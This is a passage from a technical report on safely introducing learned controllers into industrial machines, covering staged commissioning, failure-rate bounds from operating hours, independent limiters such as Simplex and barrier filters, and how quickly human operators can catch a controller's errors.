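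Shadow operation is good at finding unwanted reactions to outside events, such as the glove, but poor at finding problems that the controller's own actions would cause, because its commands are not carried out. *LC-Opt* (2025), which sets out a plan for testing AI control of data-centre cooling, describes shadow operation as checking performance on real data "without any risk". That is fair for the equipment during the shadow test, but a log with no faults leaves much of the risk of the next stage unmeasured. Engineers can reduce this gap by loading into the simulator moments when the two controllers disagreed and letting the learned controller continue from there, provided the simulated scattering of bags is realistic enough.

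### Advisory operation

Advisory operation removes part of the blind spot because the controller's choices now affect the machine. In November 2026, Evonik described an example at its subsidiary Evonik Oxeno, which uses AI models to recommend efficient operating points at chemical plants in Marl, Germany, and Antwerp, Belgium. Past operating data cover only a fraction of the possible plant states, so the developers trained the models on more than a million simulated scenarios. The software makes a recommendation within seconds, and the operator decides whether to follow it. In the first applications, steam use per unit fell by about 6%.

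Engineers learn less from this stage when operators change the controller's recommendations. If the controller for the steam heater recommends opening the valve to 60% and a cautious operator sets it to 50%, the controller never has to respond to the temperature that 60% would have produced. Engineers should log what the operator set and look for long runs of recommendations that the operator followed exactly. Twenty in a row are better evidence of how the controller would behave alone than twenty scattered over a month.

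Having the controller advise a person also works better for slow processes. A technician can approve whole picks by the packing arm but not the joint targets within each pick, so closed-loop operation is the first real test of those targets.

### Closed-loop operation within narrow limits

The controller's commands now go straight to the actuators, so engineers limit what it can do and for how long. *LC-Opt* would start with a non-critical part of the cooling system. The packing arm could start with one type of bag, at reduced speed, in an empty cell.

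*Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a fusion experiment in China that tested a controller trained in simulation to hold hot plasma at the right height with magnetic coils. On the real device, the controller took over only for very short, set windows, and the usual control system ran the rest of each pulse. The learned controller kept the plasma stable in more than ten pulses. In seven that the researchers analysed, it typically held the plasma within 1 to 5 millimetres of the target, about as accurately as the usual controller, and drove the coils less hard.

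One pulse also shows that a time limit alone can be too loose. The learned controller was in charge for 200 milliseconds, and the plasma stayed close to its target for the first half. Then the electric current in the plasma began to fall, as it does at the end of a pulse, and the plasma drifted and oscillated more. The controller was now outside the conditions it had learned to handle, but it stayed in charge because it hadn't reached the time limit. Adding a limit on the plasma current would have ended its control sooner.

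At Darmstadt, the old rules took over automatically if the middle of the buffer store went below 45 or above 85 degrees in production, and the learned controller resumed when the temperature was back in range. This suits a heating system that has to keep running, but it can hide a problem if nobody counts the handovers, since a controller that fails and resumes ten times a day still looks as if it is in service. For the packing arm, an unwanted movement should end closed-loop operation until someone has found the cause.

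During its cautious stage, *BALLAST* doubles its safety margin and makes changes half as often. It then relaxes both limits at once when it moves to full operation. Relaxing one limit at a time would make it easier for engineers to find the cause of a later failure.

### Data-centre cooling and chemical plants

Google first used AI to recommend cooling settings to its data centre operators, and later to control the cooling directly. Google and its AI company DeepMind developed the recommendation system in 2016. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that operators learned from the recommendations but found that carrying them out took too much effort and supervision. The operators asked whether the system could save as much energy without manual work.

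By 2018 the AI was controlling the cooling directly, making a new decision every five minutes. Google gave it a narrower operating range, accepting smaller savings in return for safety, and operators could switch back to the old rules at any time. Energy savings rose from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. Gamble and Gao attribute the increase to more data, so the controller that saved 30% had probably changed since its first tests.

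DeepMind and Google then worked with the building-management company Trane to test learned control outside Google's own buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports energy savings of about 9% and 13% in live experiments at two sites. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that comfort conditions held about as well as under Trane's own controllers, but describes the evidence as two field experiments rather than a lasting, broad rollout. The survey does not count the earlier data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning, meaning learning by trial and error, because the public record may instead describe a controller that plans with a learned prediction model.

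The stages of the chemical plant trial in Japan are better documented publicly. The automation company Yokogawa and the chemical maker JSR wanted an AI to control two valves on a distillation column. Operators set these valves by hand, and conventional automation had not managed to control them. Yokogawa (2022) reports that the controller learned on a plant simulator and that the companies then checked it against past data, including data from periods when something had gone wrong. Next, they gave it live data and checked whether the control was stable, whether the product met its specification and whether veteran operators were satisfied with the commands. During this evaluation, operators typed the AI's values into the control system themselves, according to Yokogawa's undated customer story *"A world's first" is now routine*.

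Closed-loop operation ran for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, at the end of an 18-month project. The plant's existing safety systems stayed in place. In the customer story, a plant employee recalls that operators phoned several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. The operators could have returned to normal control at any time.

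The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown, and Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant had formally adopted the AI after almost a year of testing. The longer trial covered conditions that the 35 winter days did not include, such as summer weather and outside temperatures that varied by about 40 degrees. According to the customer story, the AI is still in routine use.

Yokogawa has since used the same learning method in a larger plant, Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa (2025) announced in October that several AI controllers were running the removal of acid gas there. The companies trained and evaluated the controllers on a simulator, then introduced them in three phases, section by section. In early results, the process used 10% to 15% less steam and amine, the liquid that absorbs the acid gas. A detailed evaluation was still under way.

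These accounts come mostly from the companies involved, and they report energy, quality and workload. None includes a count of unwanted valve movements or cooling commands. They are good evidence that staged commissioning can get a learned controller into useful service, but they don't show how often it makes mistakes.

### Why operating hours are not enough

Suppose the packing arm runs for *n* hours without an unwanted action. If such actions occur independently at an average rate of λ an hour, the chance of seeing none is e^(−λ*n*). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

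e^(−λ*n*) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996/*n*, or about 3/*n*.

A 300-hour trial with no unwanted actions therefore supports a claim of fewer than one unwanted action per 100 hours. Yokogawa does not state whether the AI at the JSR plant made any unwanted valve movements in its 840 hours. If it made none, the upper bound would be one per 280 hours.

Showing by test that a controller fails less than once per million hours takes 3 million hours without a failure, or about 342 years on one machine running day and night. Performance level d requires roughly that failure rate for a robot's enabling switch. Engineers can estimate a switch's reliability from the known failure rates of its parts, but a neural network has no such parts.

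A single unwanted action raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the team would need 4.7 million hours. If engineers retrain the controller to remove the error, the count of hours restarts at zero, because the earlier hours were run on a different controller. Testing many versions also weakens the evidence. If 20 versions all have a true rate exactly at the bound, each has a 5% chance of a clean trial, so there is a 64% chance that at least one passes by luck.

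The formula assumes that someone notices every unwanted action. If the log records only half of them, the bound doubles. The formula also assumes that the hours are independent, but a hundred hours with the same bags under the same lamps may provide little more evidence than one hour.

The same calculation works for a count of actions instead of hours. *BALLAST* lets its security system move to full operation after 5,000 changes without a violation, which gives a bound of 3/5,000, or 0.06% per change. At full speed the system may make 720 changes a day, so a system that passes could still commit a violation about every two days. This estimate assumes that changes are equally risky under the cautious and full settings.

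### Fleets, simulators and difficult tests

A fleet collects operating hours faster than a single machine. A thousand packing arms running day and night would reach 3 million hours in 125 days. Their hours can be combined only if all the arms run the same controller version in reasonably similar conditions. If 999 of the arms never err but one beside a window makes an unwanted movement every 1,000 hours, the fleet averages one unwanted movement per million hours. The person who works beside that arm faces a rate 1,000 times the fleet average.

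Simulators are faster still. A thousand simulated arms running at ten times normal speed would finish in under two weeks. But the measured rate applies to the factory only if the simulator includes whatever causes the errors. If low winter sun through a window causes errors, they won't appear in a simulator that leaves out the sunlight, however long it runs.

Deliberately difficult tests use the time better. Suppose a glove lands in the bin once every 1,000 hours. Instead of waiting, engineers put gloves there 3,000 times, in different colours, positions and light, and the arm never grasps one. The upper bound is one error per 1,000 gloves, so the rate of unwanted grasps from this cause is below

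(1/1,000) × (1/1,000) = one in a million hours.

At one scene a minute, the tests take 50 hours instead of 342 years. But if gloves appear every 100 hours, the bound is ten times higher. The 3,000 scenes must also represent the gloves that appear in practice. The calculation covers only gloves, so engineers need a similar test for every other cause, and the risks from all of them add up.

The list of causes is the hardest part to get right. Boeing tested unwanted MCAS movements without the faulty sensor that would accompany them, and Airbus had not fully considered repeated spikes from one unit. Shadow operation and fleet records can add causes that nobody thought of, which can become new difficult scenes. Even so, tests alone seem unlikely to establish a rate below one in a million for a controller that works from camera images. That is a good reason not to let the safety of people near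 the packing arm depend on its learned controller.

### When to test again

Test results apply to one combination of model, product and equipment. A sensible rule is to restart at the earliest stage whose results the change could have affected:

| Change | What may no longer hold | Where to restart |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Any earlier result, since retraining can alter commands in unrelated scenes | Simulation, with every earlier difficult scene |
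| New product | Recognition and handling | Simulation, then shadow operation with the new product |
| New camera or sensor | Images, calibration and timing | Simulation of the new readings, then real control hardware |
| New gripper or valve | The effect of each command | Simulation with new measurements |
| New computer or network | Timing | Real control hardware |

The later stages can be shorter when a new version of the controller is tested. It can run in shadow beside the old one, and engineers can concentrate on scenes where the two disagree. If the versions nearly always agree, the blind spot of shadow mode matters less, because the old version already creates much the same situations as the new one would. Small differences can still add up once the new version is in control, so it should go through closed-loop operation within narrow limits again.

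Equipment changes can be easy to overlook because the software stays the same. Luo and colleagues mention a correction that stops working once someone replaces the gripper. For an energy plant, Lademann and colleagues expect that gradual wear, added components or a new pricing scheme may require engineers to adapt the simulator and retrain the controller. Returning to an older model may also be unsafe if the equipment has changed since that model passed its tests.

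Yokogawa's accounts differ on what happened after the maintenance shutdown in Japan. The 2023 announcement lists as a benefit that the same AI model could remain in use after modifications to the plant, while the customer story describes a new, more stable version starting in April 2022. Both could be true if the old model still worked but the plant preferred the new one. In that case, a second controller produced part of the year-long record. Neither account describes the tests that the new version passed before it began controlling the valves.

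Frequent updates leave less time to gather evidence about each version. A developer who releases a new version every month gets about 730 hours per arm before the count restarts. To support a rate below one unwanted action per million hours from operating hours alone, the developer would need more than 4,000 arms running continuously that month without an unwanted action.

General-purpose robot models are supposed to reduce this work, because they can take on new tasks with little retraining. The readiness assessment by Kube and colleagues, introduced earlier, covers skill and also areas such as safety, response time and integration with other equipment. The highest-rated models tended to do well in only a few of these areas. The researchers checked the 48,276 individual judgements against experts' views, but a language model helped to make them, so a single score deserves some caution.

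Such an assessment can help a factory decide which models are worth testing. It can't replace the stages, because the result depends on the factory's own bags, cameras and gripper. A general-purpose model may need more testing than a specialised one, since an operator can give it a new task by typing a sentence. The factory would have to restrict the arm to tested instructions or treat each new kind of task as a new product.

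## What can block a wrong command without waiting for a person?

If tests can't show that a learned controller is safe enough near people, something outside the controller has to keep its errors from doing harm. An independent limiter is a simpler mechanism, separate from the controller, that checks or restricts commands before they reach the actuator. It works the same way regardless of why the controller chose a command, and it can act before a person notices a problem.

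An incident over Arizona in May 2016 shows how little time a person can have to intervene. A student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out in a hard turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor noticed the danger in good time but was in another aircraft, with no way to move the controls, and called three times over the radio for the student to recover. As the third call went out, the student's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the case to introduce a tutorial on limiters.

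### Stops, limits and interlocks

The simplest limiter is a mechanical stop. A steel block beside the packing arm's base joint keeps the arm from turning towards a walkway, whatever the software commands. A similar block can keep a steam valve from opening more than 70%. Neither needs a sensor or power. But a mechanical stop protects only the space behind it, so the block on the arm doesn't protect a hand in the bin.

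Speed and force limits reduce the harm an unwanted arm movement can do. A moving arm's energy grows with the square of its speed, so halving the speed cuts the energy to a quarter. A force limit matters more when the arm presses a hand against the side of the bin, which can cause injury even at low speed. Both limits belong in the motor drives or the safety controller, not in the learned model.

An interlock makes two states mutually exclusive. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a lift, whose doors can't open while it is moving and which can't move while its doors are open. The gate switch on the packing cell works the same way, and in a process plant an interlock can hold a drain valve shut while the inlet is open. An interlock fails to protect if its signal is false, as happens when people fix a spare actuator into a gate switch so that the gate registers as closed while it is open.

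Two-step arming requires two commands for one action. For example, a controller might have to arm a dosing valve and then command it to open within two seconds. This keeps a single corrupted message from opening the valve, but it does little against a controller that has misjudged the situation, because the same misjudgement produces both commands. If a level switch in the tank arms the valve instead, the controller and the switch both have to be wrong for the valve to open when it shouldn't.

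### Switching to a simpler controller

Fixed limits must suit the worst case, so they restrict the machine all the time, whereas the Simplex architecture intervenes only when it has to. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts as a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers originally proposed the design as a way to try out new controllers on critical systems.

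The safe controller only has to maintain or recover safety, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out, so it doesn't need all of the other controller's abilities. In the packing cell, it might brake the arm along its current path and keep the gripper closed without being able to recognise a bag.

Switching to the safe controller early enough is difficult. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour hasn't hit anything yet, but it can no longer avoid the wall. Hobbs and colleagues therefore count a state as safe only if the machine can stay within its safety limits from then on. One way to check this is to calculate where each command would take the arm, then simulate the safe controller from that point. If the simulated braking ends short of every boundary, the command goes through. Otherwise, the safe controller takes over immediately,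 from a position that passed the same check one step earlier.

Engineers must also decide when the learned controller gets control back. Auto GCAS returns control once the aircraft is clear of the ground. For the packing arm, it is better to withhold control until someone has looked for the cause.

The proof behind this arrangement makes no assumptions about the learned controller, so engineers don't have to repeat it after every retraining. But it depends on a model of the machine. If a worn brake or a heavier gripper makes the stopping distance longer than the model predicts, the monitor will switch too late.

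A Simplex design can also be too restrictive, because it lets the learned controller operate only where engineers have certified that the safe controller can recover. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that enlarges this region by switching between several safe controllers. The design stayed safe under injected faults, and it shielded a mobile robot's controller that had learned by imitation.

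### Filters that change a command

A safety filter keeps the learned controller in charge but alters its commands where necessary. Engineers choose a function *h* that is positive when the machine is safe and zero at the boundary. The filter then permits only commands that satisfy the barrier condition

*ḣ* + α(*h*) ≥ 0,

where *ḣ* is the rate at which *h* would change under the command, and α is a function that is zero at the boundary and grows with *h*. Far from the boundary, *h* may fall quickly. At the boundary, it may not fall at all.

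Suppose the packing arm's gripper must not cross a vertical plane between the bin and the walkway. Let *h* be the distance *d* to the plane in metres. If the gripper approaches at speed *v*, then *ḣ* is −*v*. With α(*h*) = 2*h*, the condition becomes

−*v* + 2*d* ≥ 0, so *v* ≤ 2*d*.

At 25 centimetres from the plane, the gripper may approach at up to 0.5 metres a second. If the learned controller commands 0.8, the filter reduces the speed to 0.5 and leaves any sideways movement unchanged. The limit falls as the gripper gets closer, so a gripper moving at the limit keeps slowing down and never quite reaches the plane.

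A real arm also needs room to brake. If it can slow by at most 2 metres per second every second, full braking works only from speeds up to √(2 × 2 × *d*), or 2√*d*. Hobbs and colleagues derive the same kind of limit for a vehicle approaching a wall. A Simplex monitor could let the gripper reach that speed and then brake hard, whereas the filter slows it earlier and more gently:

| Distance to the plane | Highest speed under the filter | Highest speed from which full braking works |
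|---|---|---|
| 50 cm | 1.00 m/s | 1.41 m/s |
| 25 cm | 0.50 m/s | 1.00 m/s |
| 10 cm | 0.20 m/s | 0.63 m/s |
| 1 cm | 0.02 m/s | 0.20 m/s |

Beyond 50 centimetres, the rule *v* ≤ 2*d* would allow speeds too high for the arm to slow fast enough to keep within the rule, so this arm also needs a general limit of 1 metre a second. These figures are right only if the measured distance is accurate. If the reading is a tenth of a second old, a gripper approaching at 0.5 metres a second is five centimetres closer than it appears.

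It is less clear whether switching between controllers or filtering commands runs more smoothly. Hobbs and colleagues associate switching with chatter, rapid changes in the commands that can wear out actuators, and present filters as the solution. Jäger and colleagues list chatter as a drawback of filters. Whether it occurs probably depends on the design, so engineers should check for it on the real machine whichever method they use.

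Filters can prevent collisions and still leave the machine unable to do its job. In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) had a real arm put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer, with an obstacle always in the direct path. They trained two vision-language-action models on 200 demonstrations per task and ran each model 20 times on each task. Without a filter, the arm hit the obstacle in every run. With a filter, the arm never hit the obstacle, but it completed the task in only 5% of runs with one model and 40% with the other. The filter had pushed the arm into positions that the training data didn't cover, and the models couldn't continue the task from there.

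With the filter on, demonstrations that took more varied paths raised the success rate to between 65% and 90%. Even with these demonstrations, when the researchers switched the filter off for one model on the sponge task, the arm collided in 20% to 35% of runs with familiar kinds of obstacle and in 50% to 65% with unfamiliar ones.

The filter's guarantee is also limited, because the filter took the obstacle's position from a learned image detector and measured the distance only from the end of the arm. Its calculation would not have covered an obstacle that the detector missed, or one beside the arm's elbow.

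### When the limiter acts needlessly

People may switch off a limiter that brakes for no reason. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up by the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) would probably lead pilots to switch it off. Its developers therefore ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second and preventing collisions third. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers concluded that an automatic pull-up would not be a nuisance if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment to avoid the ground.

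Using two limiters can reduce either missed triggers or false ones, depending on whether one or both must trigger to block a command. Suppose two sensors watch the packing arm's bin. Each triggers falsely 0.1 times a year and has a 1% chance of failing to trigger when a hand enters.

If either sensor can stop the arm, the effect is similar to that of the two shutdown valves described earlier. Spurious stops double to about 0.2 a year, and the chance that both sensors miss the hand is only 0.01%.

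If both must agree, one missed detection is enough to leave the arm running. The probability of that is

1 − 0.99² = 0.0199, or about 2%.

Spurious stops become very rare, because two false signals have to overlap to cause one. If each sensor gives 0.1 false signals a year, and each signal lasts *T* years before someone repairs the sensor, two overlap about 2 × 0.1² × *T* times a year. If repairs take eight hours, that is roughly once in 55,000 years.

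These figures assume that the sensors fail independently. Now suppose that 5% of each sensor's errors, of both kinds, have a cause that affects both sensors, such as dust or a shared power supply. With voting by either sensor, the chance that both fail becomes

(0.95 × 0.01)² + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00059, or 0.059%.

The other results follow in the same way:

| Arrangement | Spurious stops a year, independent | Spurious stops a year, 5% shared | Failure to stop, independent | Failure to stop, 5% shared |
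|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1% | 1% |
| Either can stop the arm | 0.2 | 0.195 | 0.01% | 0.059% |
| Both must agree | 0.00002 | 0.005 | 1.99% | 1.94% |

Faults shared by both sensors greatly reduce the main advantage of each arrangement and have little effect on its main weakness. When either sensor can stop the arm, shared faults make the arm about six times as likely to keep moving when it should stop as it would be if the sensors failed independently. When both sensors must agree, shared faults cause a spurious stop once in 200 years instead of once in 55,000. Adding more sensors of the same kind doesn't help much, because shared faults alone leave a 0.05% chance that all of them miss the hand.

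For two learned models, the shared part could be far above 5%. The models that Huang and colleagues tested came from different developers, yet both hit the obstacle every time. Their shared training demonstrations included obstacles but never one that blocked the path, so neither model had an example of going around one. The result shows that two different networks can be wrong in the same place, but the researchers chose a situation that would expose this gap, so it doesn't measure how often the models would share errors in ordinary work. If all their errors coincided, a second model would add nothing to the first. A pressure mat or a light barrier is a better check on a camera model because it detects people in another way.

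A limiter's value also depends on how often it has to block a command. The illustrative controller above produced 0.036 unwanted commands an hour, or 72 in a 2,000-hour working year. If all of them needed blocking, a limiter that fails 1% of the time would let through 0.72 commands a year. The pair with shared faults, where either sensor can act, would let through one in about 24 years. Mattiuzzo and colleagues therefore want the risk assessment to state how often a learned controller may trigger the safety functions behind it. Even if the proof for a limiter still holds after retraining, engineers have to check that the new controller doesn't trigger the limiter more often than the old one did.

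### Machines that are not safe when they stop

So far, the limiter has stopped the arm as a last resort. Stopping can be the wrong response for other machines or at certain moments. Physical actions are "not atomic" (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026, *Physical AI Safety*), so stopping one halfway can create risks of its own.

A crane's limiter should block further lifting and slow the trolley gradually. If a trolley carrying a load on a ten-metre rope stops instantly from one metre a second, the load swings about a metre beyond it and could hit a person or a wall. Spring-loaded brakes can hold the load if the power fails. Once the trolley has stopped, the load is still in the air, so somebody has to decide where to put it down.

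A chemical reaction cannot always be brought to a standstill like a moving machine. Suppose a plant slowly adds one liquid to another, and the mixture gives off heat. Closing every valve would stop the feed, but it would also cut off the cooling water while the liquids already in the vessel kept reacting. It is safer to shut the feed valve, keep the cooling valve open and keep the stirrer running. Springs can move both valves to those positions without power, but the stirrer needs a backup power supply. Restarting a stopped stirrer can also be dangerous, because unmixed liquids that have built up may then react all at once.

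Some machines need a safe state that involves movement. Hobbs and colleagues cite fixed-wing aircraft, which can fly in circles over a clear area. They also describe conflicts between two protective actions. An aircraft about to hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace might avoid the ground first and cross the airspace boundary as a result. Engineers have to rank such outcomes in advance because the limiter must act before a person could decide.

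Gill-Lakhowal recommends defining an approved exit state for each stage of an action. Engineers can then test the machine by choosing random moments to withdraw its permission to act and comparing what it does with the plan. They should also record how quickly the withdrawal reaches the actuator. For the packing arm, the tests would include moments when the gripper is half closed, when a bag is in the air and when the arm is deep inside the box.

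### A neural safety monitor on a production line

The limiters described so far are mostly conventional, even when they depend on a learned detector. The system in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, April 2026) gives a neural network a more central role. Its two robot arms insert and solder cables on an electric-motor line in Pohang, South Korea. They worked without a fence while people brought materials and took away finished motors. In 5 hours and 10 minutes, the arms completed 108 motors, and two of the 324 cable connections failed.

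A laser scanner measures the space around the table in three dimensions. Ten times a second, a neural network estimates which parts of that space contain something other than the robot. If an object enters an outer zone, the robot slows to 70% of its normal speed. If it enters the inner zone, the robot stops. Conventional software enforces the speed limits, and the robot also stops when it detects a collision. The source cited for the collision detection describes a deep-learning method, so this backup may not be as different from the network as it seems.

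The benefit is fewer unnecessary stops. The researchers replayed recordings from the production of ten motors and estimated that their monitor added 9% to production time. A conventional rule that stopped the robot whenever anything came within 20 centimetres of the table added 23%. They also tried zones that grow and shrink with the robot's speed, which added 11%. In that version, the robot must keep a distance of

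*S* = *v*ₕ(*t*ᵣ + *t*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ*t*ᵣ + *b* + *C* + *z*,

where *v*ₕ and *v*ᵣ are the speeds of the person and the robot, *t*ᵣ the system's reaction time, *t*ₛ the stopping time, *b* the braking distance, *C* a margin and *z* the uncertainty in both positions. A slow network is costly here. For a person walking at 1.6 metres a second, every extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 16 centimetres, before counting the robot's own movement.

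The safety evidence is weaker than the production evidence. At the reduced speed, the calculated impact energy was at most 0.295 joules, which is below the limits used for the hands, arms and chest but 2.7 times the limit for the face. The researchers consider contact with the head unlikely because the robot works at heights between 0.9 and 1.2 metres, though someone bending over the table could put their head there. The robot would have to slow to about 43% of normal speed to meet the limit for the face.

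The extended safety analysis also doesn't include how often the network misses a person. The network learned about intruding objects from simulated boxes. The real recordings used in training, less than eight minutes in all, contained no people and served to reduce false alarms. Kim and colleagues call the monitor a research prototype, not a certified safety system. One shift without a reported injury can't show that it fails rarely enough to be certified.

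### Should a learned component perform a safety function?

Michael Bearman takes the strictest position, arguing in EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026) that AI can make a warehouse more efficient but should not be responsible for safety. The main technical argument against giving AI that responsibility is that there is no accepted way to establish a complex network's reliability. Mattiuzzo and colleagues would accept learned software setting a vehicle's speed only if there were a recognised development method and a way to check the software's reliability, and if the complete function reached the required level. A check after each round of learning would also have to confirm that the vehicle still respects its limits.

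The objection is more to complexity than to learning. The same paper accepts a decision tree that checks for faulty sensors in an aluminium casting plant and triggers a stop. Because the tree is fixed and its rules are readable, people can assess it with established methods.

Conventional safety functions handle some situations badly, which is one argument for learned ones. Hsu (2026) observes in *Physical AI commercialization's safety gap* that existing frameworks assume predictable machines in controlled surroundings. People also have a reason to bypass a scanner that stops the robot whenever a sleeve passes. And some hazards are hard to define as a distance. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a learned filter for an arm that had to pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling them. The filter removed the controller's unsafe movements without hindering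 the task overall, although from one starting position it sometimes pushed the controller outside its training data. An open container of acid would pose the same problem, with a more serious hazard if it spilled.

Another argument is that a component doesn't have to be trustworthy if something checks each of its outputs. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) uses checks while the system runs instead of verifying the backup controller in advance. In one case study, groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions even though the networks occasionally produced unsafe commands. The check provided the final protection, so the result supports learned backup controllers more than learned safety functions. The method requires a hazard that the check can calculate. It is much easier for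 software to work out whether two known flight paths cross than whether a camera image contains a hand.

A learned monitor can safely be added to a machine if stopping the machine is safe, the monitor can only slow or stop it, and a conventional device can always stop it too. The monitor may then detect hazards that the device misses, but it will also cause some extra stops. Mattiuzzo and colleagues accept a weaker version, in which a system that keeps learning sounds a warning when someone enters a danger zone that already has adequate protection.

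But an addition of this kind can't produce the time saving seen in Pohang. Extra production time fell there from 23% to 9% because the network replaced the cruder stopping rule, so the robot kept moving when that rule would have stopped it. The dispute is about this replacement, and justifying it would require measurements of how often the network misses people. Until those are available, a factory that wants the packing arm to work beside people should let a network add stops but not cancel any.

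## How often do operators catch a controller's errors in time?

An operator watching a fast machine will probably catch fewer than half of its unwanted movements in time, because many are over before anyone can reach a stop button. Operators are likely to catch more if the machine is slow or an alert sounds early. None of the studies cited here counted how many errors factory workers catch when they supervise a learned controller, so any estimate has to combine simple timing calculations with experiments on driving, flight simulation and control rooms, and with findings from accident investigations.

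### The steps of a catch

Suppose the packing arm swings the wrong way, towards a colleague's hand. An operator stands nearby, already watching, with a stop button within reach. These illustrative times show what has to happen before the arm stops:

| Step | What it involves | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Look | The operator's eyes are on the arm, not on a screen or a colleague | 0 s, if already looking |
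| Notice | The operator sees the arm move | 0.3 s |
| Understand | The operator realises that this is not a normal pick | 0.4 s |
| Decide | The operator chooses to stop the arm instead of waiting to see what it does | 0.2 s |
| Act | The operator reaches for the button and presses it | 0.4 s |
| Machine stops | The signal takes 0.1 s to arrive, and then the arm brakes | 0.3 s at full speed |

The human steps take 1.3 seconds. An arm moving at 1.5 metres a second travels 1.5 metres in one second of human delay, so it covers 1.95 metres before the operator has pressed anything. The total distance is

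*d* = *v*(*t*ₕ + *t*ₛ) + *v*²/2*a*,

where *v* is the arm's speed, *t*ₕ the human delay, *t*ₛ the signal delay and *a* the braking. If the arm can slow by 7.5 metres per second every second, the results are:

| Speed | Distance before the arm stops |
|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s | 2.25 m |
| 250 mm/s | 35 cm |
| 33 mm/s | 5 cm |

Better brakes would hardly help at full speed, because braking accounts for only 15 centimetres of the 2.25 metres the arm travels. A half-metre swing at that speed lasts a third of a second, so it ends at about the time the operator notices it. The operator has a real chance of stopping the arm in time at the two lower speeds, which are the test-mode limits described earlier.

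In a process plant, the operator may have far more time. If the steam heater's temperature rises by one degree a minute towards a limit 20 degrees away, the operator has 20 minutes to act, so reaching for a button quickly doesn't matter. The operator is then most likely to fail at noticing the rise or understanding its cause.

### From timing to a catch rate

Suppose 40% of the packing arm's unwanted movements leave enough time for someone to stop them, and an attentive operator catches 90% of those. Supervision then stops

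0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36, or 36% of them.

The operator stops 36% of the controller's errors, misses 4%, and has too little time to stop the other 60%. Even a perfect operator would stop only 40%. If slowing the arm gave the operator enough time to stop 80% of errors, the same operator would stop 72%, because they catch 90% of the errors they have time to stop.

The 90% figure applies to an operator who is watching. If the operator looks away a third of the time and misses every error that begins then, the catch rate falls from 36% to 24%.

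The operator also has to leave normal movements alone. In the earlier example, the arm makes 360 picks and produces 0.036 unwanted commands an hour. An operator who mistakenly stops one normal pick in a thousand causes 0.36 needless stops an hour. At a catch rate of 36%, that makes about 28 needless stops for every error caught in time. An operator with that record has good reason to wait a moment longer before pressing the button again, and at full speed the arm travels another metre or so in that moment.

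### How long people take to respond

The best-studied response of this kind is a driver taking back control from an automated car. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) compiled 520 average take-over times from 129 studies, almost all of which used driving simulators. The times ran from an alert or a critical event until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. Drivers started with their hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals, much as a robot operator's hand is normally off the stop button.

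The averages vary enormously. In one study, drivers braked at a conspicuous red stop sign after 0.87 seconds. In another, which gave them a 60-second countdown, they took 19.8 seconds. Zhang and colleagues also describe an earlier review of 25 studies, in which the average was about three seconds. For the time limits that researchers used most often, its results were:

| Time available | Average time to take over |
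|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.14 s |
| 4 s | 2.05 s |
| 6 s | 2.69 s |
| 7 s | 3.04 s |

Drivers used between 38% and 51% of the time they had to take over. They were probably not responding as fast as they could, so Zhang and colleagues want researchers to separate drivers' ability to take over from their motivation to do so. According to Liang's (2025) summary of the meta-analysis, longer time limits were associated with slower but better takeovers.

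Drivers took longer to take over if they were holding a device or doing something else that required their eyes. They were quicker in urgent situations, after practising a takeover earlier in the experiment, and when the alert included a sound or vibration rather than only a visual signal. Age had no consistent effect. A factory can apply several of these findings, for example by giving operators an audible alarm and regular practice.

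At 1.5 metres a second, the packing arm would travel 1.3 metres during even the average response of 0.87 seconds. An average also hides the slow responses, which matter most for safety. Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that collisions are outliers in the distribution of takeover times. As an illustration, if takeover times followed a skewed (lognormal) distribution with an average of three seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, about one response in eleven would take longer than five seconds.

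Martens and Zhang add that the participants knew they were in an experiment, and that the meta-analysis measured how soon drivers intervened, not how well. Taking the wheel after two seconds and steering into the next lane would count as a fast takeover. Operators doing routine work are likely to be slower than these figures suggest.

### Watching a machine that rarely fails

Many errors come without an alert, so the operator has to spot them unaided. The classic evidence on sustained watching is Mackworth (1950). Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, concludes from it and similar studies that even a highly motivated person can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. The illustrative packing controller produces one unwanted command in about 28 hours of running, so most shifts would pass without one. The Machinery Regulation's principle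 of avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration fits this research.

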